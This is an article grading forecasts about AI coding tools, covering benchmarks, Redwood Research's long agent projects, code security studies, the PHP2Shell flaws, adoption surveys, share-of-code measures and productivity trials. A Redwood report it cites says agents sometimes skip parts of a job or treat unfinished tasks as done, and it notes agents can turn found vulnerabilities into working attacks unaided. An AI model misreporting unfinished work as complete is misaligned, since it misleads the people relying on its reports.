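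Newer tests are meant to measure what SWE-bench left out. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, meaning accept it into the official code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model's launch in November. The lower score doesn't mean that the models got worse. A maintainer can turn down a working change because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project, and SWE-bench didn't test for that. Cognition and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so they have an interest in which tests get attention.

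### Software that would take a person months

The best evidence on forecasts about whole programs comes from projects of that scale. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes two. A Redwood researcher gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people between three and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then left the agents mostly alone, apart from reminders. The agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On one project, they beat or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but other features were missing and bugs remained. The second looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent.

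The post explains why the errors that made Codex fail no longer pile up. An agent can write tests, run its program against them and fix what fails, repeating this hundreds of times, so a mistake on one step delays the work but no longer ruins the result. This works when correctness is easy to check and the job needs no new ideas. For such tasks, the researcher estimated, as of 1 March 2026, that publicly available models had a 50% chance of completing work that would take a person between a month and several years. He allowed the AI a budget similar to the cost of a human doing the same job, far more than Welsh's 12 cents a day. He had expected the gap between these tasks and METR's test suite to be about fourfold and now thinks it is around twentyfold.

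The estimate depends heavily on how often the agent has to succeed. For a 90% success rate, the researcher expected the agent to manage tasks lasting hours or days at the end of 2026. The AI tended to stop early, choose poor priorities and let the code get untidy even when told to clean up.

Grading the forecasts against this evidence gives a mixed picture.

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
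|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and colleagues: AI helps with review, bug fixes, tests and refactoring | 2027 | Extending a trend, interested party | Borne out |
| Welsh: Copilot writes the rest of a file | February 2026 | Extending a trend, interested party | Borne out |
| Welsh: computer science ends | 2030 | Extending a trend, interested party | Not yet due |
| Grace and colleagues: even chance that AI can build a payment site | 2028 | Average of many people's reasoning | Borne out |
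| Twitter in March 2023, as Comeau recalls it: machines write all software | A few months | From a task to a whole job | Wrong |
| *GitHub CoPilot isn’t changing the future*: no big change "anytime soon" | None | Analogy, present faults | Too vague to score |
| Marcus: no reliable, bug-free program of 10,000 lines | 2029 | Present faults | Not yet due |

Two of these grades need defending. Bird and colleagues' forecast was easy to meet, since "helping" with a task is much easier than doing it. But it included a list and a deadline at a time when Copilot could only suggest the next few lines, and by May 2025 GitHub was selling an agent that fixed bugs and ran the tests by itself. The payment site's grade is an inference. AI tools could plainly write software of that size by early 2026, and under the survey's definition it doesn't matter whether a lab built that particular site.

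Whether the 2021 column was right depends on what the writer meant by "soon." Agents came into everyday use about four years after it appeared, so the forecast was right if "soon" meant two years and wrong if it meant five.

Marcus's forecast can reasonably be scored in two ways. On Manifold's looser terms, AI has passed or is close to passing. On Marcus's own terms, it has not passed, because the programs in the Redwood experiments had bugs and the agents were not reliable. Length is no longer the obstacle. At Welsh's figure of 100 lines a day, three to twelve months of work comes to between 6,500 and 26,000 lines. If Marcus's original claim still holds in 2029, it will probably be because he required the code to be "bug-free". He based his argument on the long tail of unusual cases, which has not stopped AI from writing large programs.

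Welsh's vaguer prediction, that models would replace software itself, has not come true so far. He expected models to carry out most tasks directly, with no conventional program in between, according to MIT CSAIL's *Large Language Models and The End of Programming*, the announcement of one of his talks. In 2026 agents write a lot of software, and most of it is conventional programs, such as the C compiler in the Redwood post, which Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Welsh said "eventually" in the announcement and about a decade in the interview, so it is too early to call this prediction wrong. The first half of his vision was popular by March 2026, when Willison (2026) praised a *New York Times Magazine* feature, based on interviews with more than 70 developers, whose subtitle was "The End of Computer Programming as We Know It".

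### Whether the code is any good

Welsh thought it would stop mattering whether the next person could understand code or change it safely. He told Farrow that if AI writes everything, nobody needs the code to be clean or modular, and that a "godawful mess of spaghetti code" is fine as long as it works. Farrow replied that a program built as one blob would be hard to repair, to speed up or to change a piece at a time.

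So far Farrow has been closer to right. Agents have to return to code that they or other agents wrote, and untidy code hinders them too. The Redwood researcher rated the code quality in both projects as low, and later found ways of working that he thought would have made it mostly acceptable. He thinks agents' judgement about code quality, which programmers call taste, is improving more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. The standards that FrontierCode tries to capture are also still those of human maintainers.

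In 2021, Chen and colleagues expected code models to keep following bad code with more bad code, even when they could do better, because the models work by continuing text. They expected the problem to persist with scale and perhaps get worse. To test this, they wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 HumanEval problems and put three of them in front of a new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code regardless helped only a little.

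A fair test of the 2021 forecast would be to run the same experiment on current models. The Redwood researcher reports "serious productivity hits" from AI that skips parts of the job or treats an unfinished task as done. There too, the model does less than it could, but the cause is different from copying the bugs in a prompt, so the report doesn't settle the forecast.

### Whether the code is secure

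A program can pass every test and still be insecure, because tests usually check what it should do and not what it should refuse to do. Chen and colleagues studied one narrow case, using five prompts to ask Codex models of different sizes for code that sets up encryption. They collected about 30,000 samples and counted a sample as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or the AES cipher in ECB mode. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the original remain visible.

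The models' code used insecure settings in a sizeable share of cases, with no clear improvement across a tenfold range of model sizes. On HumanEval, by contrast, bigger models did steadily better. Chen and colleagues suspected that the models were reproducing habits from the public code they were trained on, in which case increasing scale alone wouldn't help. They added that future models might learn to write safer code than the average developer, "though that is far from certain", a prediction too hedged to score.

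Measurements as late as 2025 still fit their suspicion. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had Copilot complete 89 scenarios in which a careless programmer could easily introduce a known type of weakness, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in July 2025, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models. The code contained a security flaw in 45% of cases. Newer and larger models were much better at writing code that ran, but their code was no safer.

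The two percentages come from different tasks and languages, so they don't show that security got worse. Both teams also deliberately chose situations where an insecure answer was available. Most code that programmers write isn't like that, so the results don't mean that 40% or 45% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. The tests are better evidence about the trend than about the overall rate, and on Veracode's tasks the trend was flat up to 2025.

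Bird and colleagues predicted that use of Copilot would "rapidly decline" if its suggestions introduced security vulnerabilities or performance problems. That condition had already been met when they wrote, because the reading list at the end of their article includes the paper by Pearce and colleagues, and they note there that Copilot can produce vulnerable code. Programmers kept using it, so the forecast is graded "wrong". Bird and colleagues assumed that people drop a tool once they learn it is unsafe, but a vulnerability usually does no harm on the day the programmer accepts the suggestion, while the time saved is obvious immediately.

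### Finding flaws in existing code

Chen and colleagues also tried using Codex to find vulnerabilities, but it did badly even compared with rudimentary scanning tools that search code for known patterns. Those tools miss flaws that depend on context, such as a page that checks who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to see it. The team expected "sufficiently capable models" to excel at finding such flaws.

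The most prominent test involved PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, the project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, after security researchers had audited the code with AI models. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline the same day. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that 70% of websites were affected and that OpenAI claimed AI had found the problem before attackers did.

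For at least one of the two PHP flaws, the AI-assisted review led people to act on a problem they already knew about. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the PHP Foundation's account, in which an outside security audit found the flaw in 2024, but the PHP team's engineers couldn't agree on a repair. Some of the options would have broken existing programs, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The team took the two flaws seriously only in August 2026, after the review by AI companies.

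That weakens the example, but PHP isn't the only evidence for the forecast. The Redwood researcher, who ran agents against relatively well-protected targets, reported that they were quite good at finding vulnerabilities and at turning them into working attacks without help. Chen and colleagues' expectation has come true, five years after Codex did worse than simple scanners. They gave no date and no measure more exact than "excel", so they get credit for the direction but not the timing.

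Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. On 19 November the PHP project patched seven more critical vulnerabilities. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete.

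## Forecasts of adoption and of the share of code written by AI

Programmers kept using Copilot after tests showed that it often wrote insecure code, so knowing what the tools could do was not enough to predict how much people would use them. The two best-known numerical forecasts of use came from GitHub's chief executive, who predicted how much code Copilot would write, and the technology research firm Gartner, which predicted how many programmers would use such tools.

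The share of code written by AI can differ greatly from the share of programmers who use it, though people often confuse the two. If ten programmers all use Copilot and each takes a tenth of their code from it, adoption is 100% and AI writes 10% of the code. If only one of the ten uses AI, and she hands her work to coding agents, adoption is 10% but the agents might write most of the team's code.

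### Dohmke's forecast of 80%

In October 2022, almost four months after Copilot went on sale, GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, said it could write up to 40% of programmers' code and would reach as much as 80% within five years, according to NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*. DP Tribune's *Microsoft's Copilot AI is making rapid progress* (2022) dates the report to 14 October, so the deadline is October 2027. According to The Decoder, one reason Dohmke expected the share to rise was that programmers would accept more and more suggestions, partly because the system would learn from the ones they rejected.

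He repeated the forecast in 2023 without the five-year deadline. In Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code "sooner than later"*, which Lifeboat reposted on 29 July 2023, he said that Copilot's average share had risen steadily since the launch and had reached 46%. The share had been 40% in October 2022, so it had risen six points in nine months. At that pace the remaining 34 points would take 51 months, until October 2027, when his five years run out. The match may be a coincidence, and the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, but 80% was a plausible extension of GitHub's own data.

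Dohmke's 80% referred to the code programmers write, not to their whole job. He told Freethink that developers write code for only two to four hours a day, and that they would have more time for the 20% they still wrote themselves. Free Press Journal's *Either You Embrace AI, Or Get Out Of This Career* quotes a later version of the forecast, in which developers themselves expected AI to write 80 to 90% of their code in two to five years. The five-year end of that range falls after his original deadline.

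When GitHub launched a business version of Copilot in February 2023, Dohmke (2023) promised in *GitHub Copilot for Business is now available* to build AI into every stage of a developer's work, from writing code to deploying it. He was selling the product and could also influence the outcome.

### How one codebase yields several shares

GitHub's 46% was narrower than "almost half the code" suggests. Dohmke told Freethink that GitHub tracked how often customers pressed tab to accept a suggestion and how much of the code came from Copilot in files where it was switched on. The figure excluded code written without Copilot, which creates a selection effect because people who find a tool useful are more likely to leave it on.

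The earlier 40% figure was easy to misread. The Decoder describes it in one place as the share of code written by AI, and in another as the share of Copilot's proposed code that programmers accepted. If a programmer accepts four of ten one-line suggestions and types another 96 lines by hand, the acceptance rate is 40%, but AI wrote 4% of the code.

Other people count commits or merged lines. A commit is a saved batch of changes with a short message. Some AI tools name themselves as co-author in that message, so anyone can search for those commits in public projects. Counting the AI's share of merged lines requires a record of which lines a model wrote, which outsiders rarely have.

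A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. In one month, a team adds 1,000 lines to files where Copilot is on, and 460 of them are accepted suggestions. If all the lines are equally long, Copilot wrote 46% of the new characters in those files. The team also types 500 lines in files where Copilot is off. Before merging, the programmers delete 160 of the accepted lines and 40 of the handwritten ones, so 300 of the remaining 1,300 lines are AI-written. They make 50 commits, and none of the messages mentions Copilot. Then they try a coding agent, which adds 700 lines in two commits that name it as co-author, and they merge all 700 lines.

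| Measure | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted characters, in files with Copilot on | 46% | 46% |
| Commits that credit an AI | 0% (0 of 50) | 4% (2 of 52) |
| Merged lines that AI wrote | 23% (300 of 1,300) | 50% (1,000 of 2,000) |

Depending on the measure, the team could truthfully say that AI writes 4%, 46% or 50% of its code. The first row doesn't change because developers don't press tab to accept an agent's work. GitHub's 2023 measure would therefore have missed the biggest change in the tools since then.

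### Gartner's forecasts of how many programmers would use the tools

On 28 November 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that 50% of enterprise software engineers would use coding tools powered by machine learning by 2027, up from fewer than 5% at the time (Alsop, 2023). Less than five months later, Gartner (2024) raised the forecast to 75% by 2028, and in July 2025 Gartner (2025) raised it to 90% by 2028.

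Gartner's starting points look low. It put use at under 10% in early 2023 and under 14% in early 2024, yet 44% of respondents to the 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, said they were using AI tools. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Someone who pasted an error message into ChatGPT at home could count as an AI user in Stack Overflow's survey, while Gartner was asking about code assistants at large employers.

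Gartner also reported in 2024 that 63% of organizations were piloting or deploying code assistants or had already deployed them, based on a survey of 598 people in the third quarter of 2023. Because this percentage counts organizations, a bank with 5,000 engineers would be included even if only ten of them were trying the tool. A majority of organizations could therefore be involved while few engineers were.

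### How many programmers use the tools

Stack Overflow's survey is the longest-running public series on the subject. Its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In 2025, 47% used them every day and another 18% every week.

ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* gives a higher figure for 2025 in its headline, and analysts' reports have since repeated it. The 84% combines the 78.5% who used AI tools in Stack Overflow's breakdown with the 5.3% who only planned to use them soon.

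The respondents are not a random sample. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that Stack Overflow recruited them mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users were more likely to take part. This could bias the result in either direction. People who like new tools may be keener to fill in a survey about them, but programmers who now ask an AI instead of visiting Stack Overflow are less likely to see the invitation. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of people said they were visiting the site less for simple questions.

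The 2026 results aren't fully comparable with those from earlier years. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask whether people used AI tools in their development process, and now asks which kinds of AI tools or agents they use at work. The survey also no longer asks whether respondents are developers by profession. The sample shrank from more than 49,000 people to 30,903.

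In Stack Overflow's new survey, 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily, and about a third of daily AI users spend four or more hours a day with AI. The share of respondents using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Over the same period, Claude Code's share among users of ready-made assistants or agents rose from 41% to 66%, overtaking GitHub Copilot, which fell from 68% to 59%.

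Copilot kept growing in absolute terms. It had 15 million users in May 2025, according to the title of Every's *GitHub's CEO on Getting 15 Million Developers to Trust AI* (2025), and Microsoft (2026) reported 50 million in its quarterly results on 29 July 2026. Microsoft didn't say how recently or how often those people had used it. Far fewer people pay for it. TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off* cites 4.7 million paid subscribers, up 75% in a year, from an earlier results call.

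GitHub, one of the most successful developer tools before Copilot, launched in 2007 and had just over 100 million users by 2023, about 16 years later. Copilot reached half that number in five years. It had a large head start because GitHub could offer it to its existing users, and individual programmers could try it without their team having to change how it worked.

Dohmke also thought that programmers had taken to it unusually fast. He told Freethink that developers usually resist changes to their set-up and return to old habits within days. He said that when about 250 GitHub employees got the first internal version in early 2021, more of them kept using it than any other product the company had built. He was describing his own company's staff and product, but surveys also show use rising from 44% to 79% of respondents in two years, which is fast for a tool that programmers choose to use.

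### How much code AI writes

The most quoted figure for AI's share of code is 4%. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) estimated on 5 February 2026 that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the AI industry's revenue and uses Claude Code heavily. The same month METR (2026), whose trials of programming speed were losing developers who didn't want to work without AI, mentioned approximately 4% as an example of data that researchers could use, but gave no method. Amplifying, which tracks Claude Code's growth, notes that Anthropic also cites the SemiAnalysis estimate. SemiAnalysis, METR and Anthropic may therefore all be quoting one measurement.

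Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives weekly counts, which make it possible to see what the percentage is doing.

| Week beginning | Public commits on GitHub | Commits by Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

All AI coding tools together accounted for roughly 5% of commits. Claude Code's commits grew about 14-fold in under six months, but its share grew only about sevenfold because total commits doubled, rising by 30 million. Its labelled commits account for only 8% of that increase. Much of the rest probably also involved AI but wasn't labelled, though people may instead have suddenly begun committing far more by hand.

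In *Determining adoption of AI through Git commits*, Tanna (2026) ran a short script over his own commits. The script counts a commit as AI if its message has a co-author line containing "claude", "gpt" or "copilot", and counts all others as human. The AI share of his commits was 0% in September 2025 (of 60 commits), 2% in January 2026, 29% in February, 44% in April and 34% in May.

In February, the month of the jump, Tanna (2026) also described his habits in *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code*. He sometimes copies snippets from a chat, or lets an agent edit the files, and then makes the commit himself once he is happy with the code. He says he will rewrite agents' commit messages even if he one day lets them commit for him. A programmer who works like this and leaves out the credit line is counted as 0% AI. So the rise in his numbers may come partly from better labelling and partly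 from more use.

Labels can also overstate AI's share. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, at one point credited Copilot as co-author on commits whether or not the programmer had used it. In a reply reproduced in the forum thread *VS Code inserting 'Co-Authored-by Copilot' into commits regardless of usage*, a developer admitted that the editor should not add the line to changes AI didn't make, and promised a fix.

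Public commits are also a small part of the total. Willison reported that commits on GitHub more than tripled during 2026 to 7.38 billion a month, with most of the increase in the second half of the year. Conffab's March count comes to about 250 million public commits a month, roughly a tenth of GitHub's implied total before the rise. Most commercial code is in private projects, where outsiders can't count commits.

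GitHub can see inside those projects, and its figures are much higher. In July 2026 Microsoft said that one in three pull requests on the site involved an agent. A pull request is a proposal to merge a set of changes, usually several commits. Microsoft didn't define "involves", so an agent that only reviewed a human's work might count. On its next results call the company used a stricter measure, reporting that agents had opened more than a third of pull requests, six times as many as half a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Neither figure measures how much of the code AI wrote, because a one-line correction and a new feature with thousands of lines each count as one pull request.

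The broadest evidence on the share of code written by AI is what programmers say about their own work. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports that in the State of AI survey of 7,258 web developers, the average share doubled from 28% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. The level is uncertain because the survey was open to anyone who came across it and few people count their lines, but the change over a year is probably more reliable. Dohmke gave a figure of 40% for Copilot in 2022. AI's share can hardly have fallen after three years of better tools, so his figure and the survey's 28% must measure different things.

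Individual teams report much higher shares. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on 27 January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from Claude Code, in a post that O'Laughlin and colleagues reproduce. A team building a coding agent has a strong reason to use it for everything, so this figure is better evidence of what is possible than of what is usual.

### Grading the forecasts

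| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke, October 2022: Copilot writes up to 80% of code | October 2027 | Extending a trend, interested party | Not yet due |
| Dohmke, 2023: 80% "sooner than later" | None | Extending a trend, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Gartner, November 2023: 50% of enterprise engineers use AI coding tools | 2027 | Extending a trend | Borne out |
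| Gartner, April 2024: 75% | 2028 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |
| Gartner, July 2025: 90% | 2028 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |
| O'Laughlin and colleagues, February 2026: Claude Code makes at least 20% of daily commits | End of 2026 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |

Dohmke's forecast of "up to 80%" was literally true once one team reached that share. A fairer test is whether AI writes an average of 80% of the code for programmers who use it. The State of AI figures suggest this is achievable, since another year of growth like the last would take the average past 80% in the spring of 2027. The last part of the increase may be slower, though, because it has to include the programmers and projects that have been slowest to adopt AI. Dohmke also said Copilot would write the code, so his forecast will be partly wrong if Claude Code and other competing tools write much of it.

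Gartner's first forecast, of 50%, can be scored more than a year early, though only by inference. In 2026, 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's question about AI tools used coding agents, but it isn't clear whether that is a share of everyone or only of those who use AI. If it covers only AI users, and overall AI use has stayed at the 2025 level of 79%, then 52% of everyone used agents. Adoption at large employers may be lower than in the rest of the sample, but Gartner's own revisions suggest that 50% was too cautious. The forecast also wasn't very difficult, since 44% of Stack Overflow's respondents were already using some kind of AI tool when Gartner made it.

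The 20% forecast for Claude Code has less than a month left. Between September and March, Claude Code's share of public commits doubled about every nine weeks, and at that rate it would have passed 20% in the summer. Growth at that pace rarely lasts, though, and the total number of commits rose so much in the second half of 2026 that Claude Code needed far more commits to reach the same share.

### Whether trust kept pace with use

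Up to 2025, programmers' use of AI rose each year while their opinion of it fell. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that favourable views in the Stack Overflow data fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. According to ITPro, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%. Some of the drop in trust may come from a neutral answer that Stack Overflow added to the questionnaire in 2025, but that answer should also have drawn people away from distrust, which rose instead.

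Part of the explanation may be that the first people to take up a tool tend to be the ones who like it, while later users include people whose colleagues or managers talked them into it. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. That could be because practice teaches people when to rely on it, or because people who distrust it don't use it every day.

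Stack Overflow (2026) reported that trust in AI rose from 31% to more than 87% in 2026. Most of that increase comes from new answer options. Respondents used to rate how much they trusted AI's accuracy, but this time they chose the situations in which they would trust it.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
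| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% combines all answers that express any trust in AI. Nearly half of all respondents trust AI only when they can easily check its output, an answer that someone who distrusts AI could also give. The share who trust it for many tasks is 23%. Favourable opinion is easier to compare across the years, and it rose only from 60% to 62%.

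Programmers mostly use AI where its work is easy to check. In the 2026 survey, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers before anyone can check the work.

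## Forecasts of how much faster programmers would work

Heavy use of AI is weak evidence that it saves programmers time, because people also keep tools that only make the work feel easier. Timing programmers with and without the tool gives better evidence. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and GitHub did this for Copilot and found that it cut the time needed for one task by 55.8%, a result that shaped expectations for the next few years.

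### One web server, 55.8% less time

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran an experiment in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or GitHub. They recruited 95 professional programmers through Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Most were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they had been coding for six years on average. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot and the other 50 to work without it.

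Everyone wrote the same JavaScript program, a toy HTTP server. A real HTTP server sends web pages to browsers, but this one only had to read the text of a request and return the right reply, such as the contents of a file, or the error code 404 if the file didn't exist. Participants started from skeleton code and 12 tests, which they could read but not change, and were timed until their code first passed all 12. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking over two and a half hours. The group without Copilot could use anything else, including web searches and Stack Overflow.

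Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, or 55.8% less time with Copilot. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) for the time saved ran from 21% to 89%. These averages leave out the 25 people who didn't finish. Fifteen of them were in the group without Copilot, so if people gave up because they were slow, the real gap was larger.

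Peng and colleagues wrote that the Copilot group finished "55.8% faster", meaning that they took 55.8% less time. At that rate, a programmer can do 2.26 times as many such tasks in a day, a 126% rise in output. Later studies often measure output, so one figure must be converted before the two are compared. Participants guessed on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, and the group that hadn't used it gave the same average answer after watching a one-minute video.

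The experiment was a good test of one task, but that task was unlike most programming. The participants had no existing code to understand, and nobody reviewed what they wrote. They knew they were done when the tests passed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, add that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on. A programmer changing a large codebase has to work out where the change belongs and what it might break, but Copilot in 2022 had access only to the file on the screen.

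Programmers also spend only part of the day writing code, two to four hours by Dohmke's estimate. If a programmer writes code for three hours of an eight-hour day and Copilot cuts all of that time by 55.8%, it saves 1.7 hours, or 21% of the day. Peng and colleagues said that the gain might differ for other tasks and that they hadn't studied code quality, but they also sketched what a gain of this size would mean for the whole economy.

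### The consultants' numbers

In June 2023, the management consultancy McKinsey published *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI* (Deniz, Gnanasambandam and colleagues, 2023), which forecast that developers could complete coding tasks "up to twice as fast". The accompanying chart, *A coding boost from AI*, showed more modest gains.

| Type of work | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| Documenting code | 45–50% |
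| Writing new code | 35–45% |
| Refactoring | 20–30% |
| Highly complex tasks | Less than 10% |

Only the top of the range for documentation is "twice as fast". McKinsey's article, *Unleashing developer productivity with generative AI*, also rounds in the tools' favour. It puts writing new code at "nearly half the time", where the chart implies 55–65%, and refactoring at nearly two-thirds, where the chart implies 70–80%. The consultants did warn that the tools saved less time on tasks developers found complex, for example because they didn't know a framework they needed. They also thought inexperienced developers gained less, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues had suggested.

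The same month, McKinsey estimated the effect on whole budgets rather than single tasks. *The economic potential of generative AI* lists software engineering among the four areas that together account for about 75% of the technology's possible value. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes McKinsey's estimate for software engineering, a productivity gain worth 20% to 45% of companies' annual spending on it. That is much more than the chart supports, because saving 35–45% on three hours of coding in an eight-hour day saves 13–17% of the day. To reach 45% of the budget, AI would have to speed up most of the other work nearly as much as it speeds up documentation.

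In July 2023 Jerry Cuomo made a smaller forecast that is easier to check, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) later reported. Cuomo modelled a five-year project to modernize an insurance company's claims system and predicted a productivity gain for each role on the team. He predicted that junior developers would be 14% more productive in the first year, almost twice the gain of any other role.

### Copilot in three companies

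The first large test of Copilot in normal work came from companies deciding whether to buy it. They gave access to a random selection of their developers and counted everyone's completed pull requests. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Two of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, and two had also worked on the web-server experiment.

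| Company | Experiment | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| All three | | 4,867 after exclusions | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. An estimate must be at least about twice its standard error for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Among the individual companies, only Microsoft's estimate meets that threshold. The combined estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

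The numbers are this noisy partly because the companies could offer Copilot but couldn't make anyone use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers who got the offer signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%, but by then the other developers had heard of AI coding tools and wanted access too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early in April. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference to allow for the people who never used the tool. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests. The offer had raised use by only about 18 percentage points on average, so the implied gain for someone who used Copilot because of it was 3.9/0.18, or about 22%. The division also increased the error from 4 points to 22. For their main estimate, Cui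 and colleagues used more weeks and gave extra weight to those in which the two groups' use of Copilot differed most.

An easier method is to follow developers before and after they adopt Copilot, without using the random assignment. On the same data, this method gave a combined gain of 6% instead of 26%, and a gain at Accenture of 53% instead of 18%. A study without random assignment can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the gain.

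Accenture had run another trial, which it abandoned after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The records of who used Copilot were missing, but a cautious guess at who did gives a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37. Including this trial lowers the combined gain to 21%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* still gives 26% in its summary but adds that "results vary across experiments". The results for code quality also varied. At Accenture, the share of builds that succeeded (a build turns source code into a program that can run) fell by 17%, while at Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests than before.

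A 26% rise in output is equivalent to spending 21% less time on each pull request, which matches the 21% of the day in the calculation above. The match is partly luck, but it shows that the web-server result and the company result can both be right. Copilot may have more than halved the time for some kinds of coding and saved about a fifth of the working day.

Google got a similar figure from a different design. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's software engineers the same complex task, typical of work at large companies, and let some of them use three AI features. The engineers with AI spent about 21% less time on it, again with a wide margin of error. By the end of 2024, forecasters therefore had two estimates based on working professionals, both of about a fifth.

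### METR's trial with experienced open-source developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial that contradicted this view. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

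Each programmer listed real bugs and feature requests they wanted to deal with, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. On the 136 tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an agent that can edit files and run commands, and used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time.

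METR's trial timed programmers on a fixed list of tasks they had already committed to, so only the time could change. This is a better measure than counting pull requests. With AI, a programmer may write longer code or split one change into three pull requests, which raises the count although nobody has done more work.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

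T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the programmer's own forecast of the time without AI, included to correct for difficulty. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The correction mattered because the tasks with AI were, by chance, a little harder. Programmers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. A plain comparison of averages gave 34% more time with AI, and the equation gave 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

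AI slowed down three-quarters of the programmers. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations and found some for five. The programmers overestimated how much AI was helping, so they used it when they shouldn't have. They knew their projects very well, which left little for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, the AI's code was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people build up over years, such as which odd line has to stay because old data depends on it. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers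 knew well. One of them said of a specialized part of the code he maintained that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another found the AI "super helpful" for unfamiliar work, such as a kind of test he had never written.

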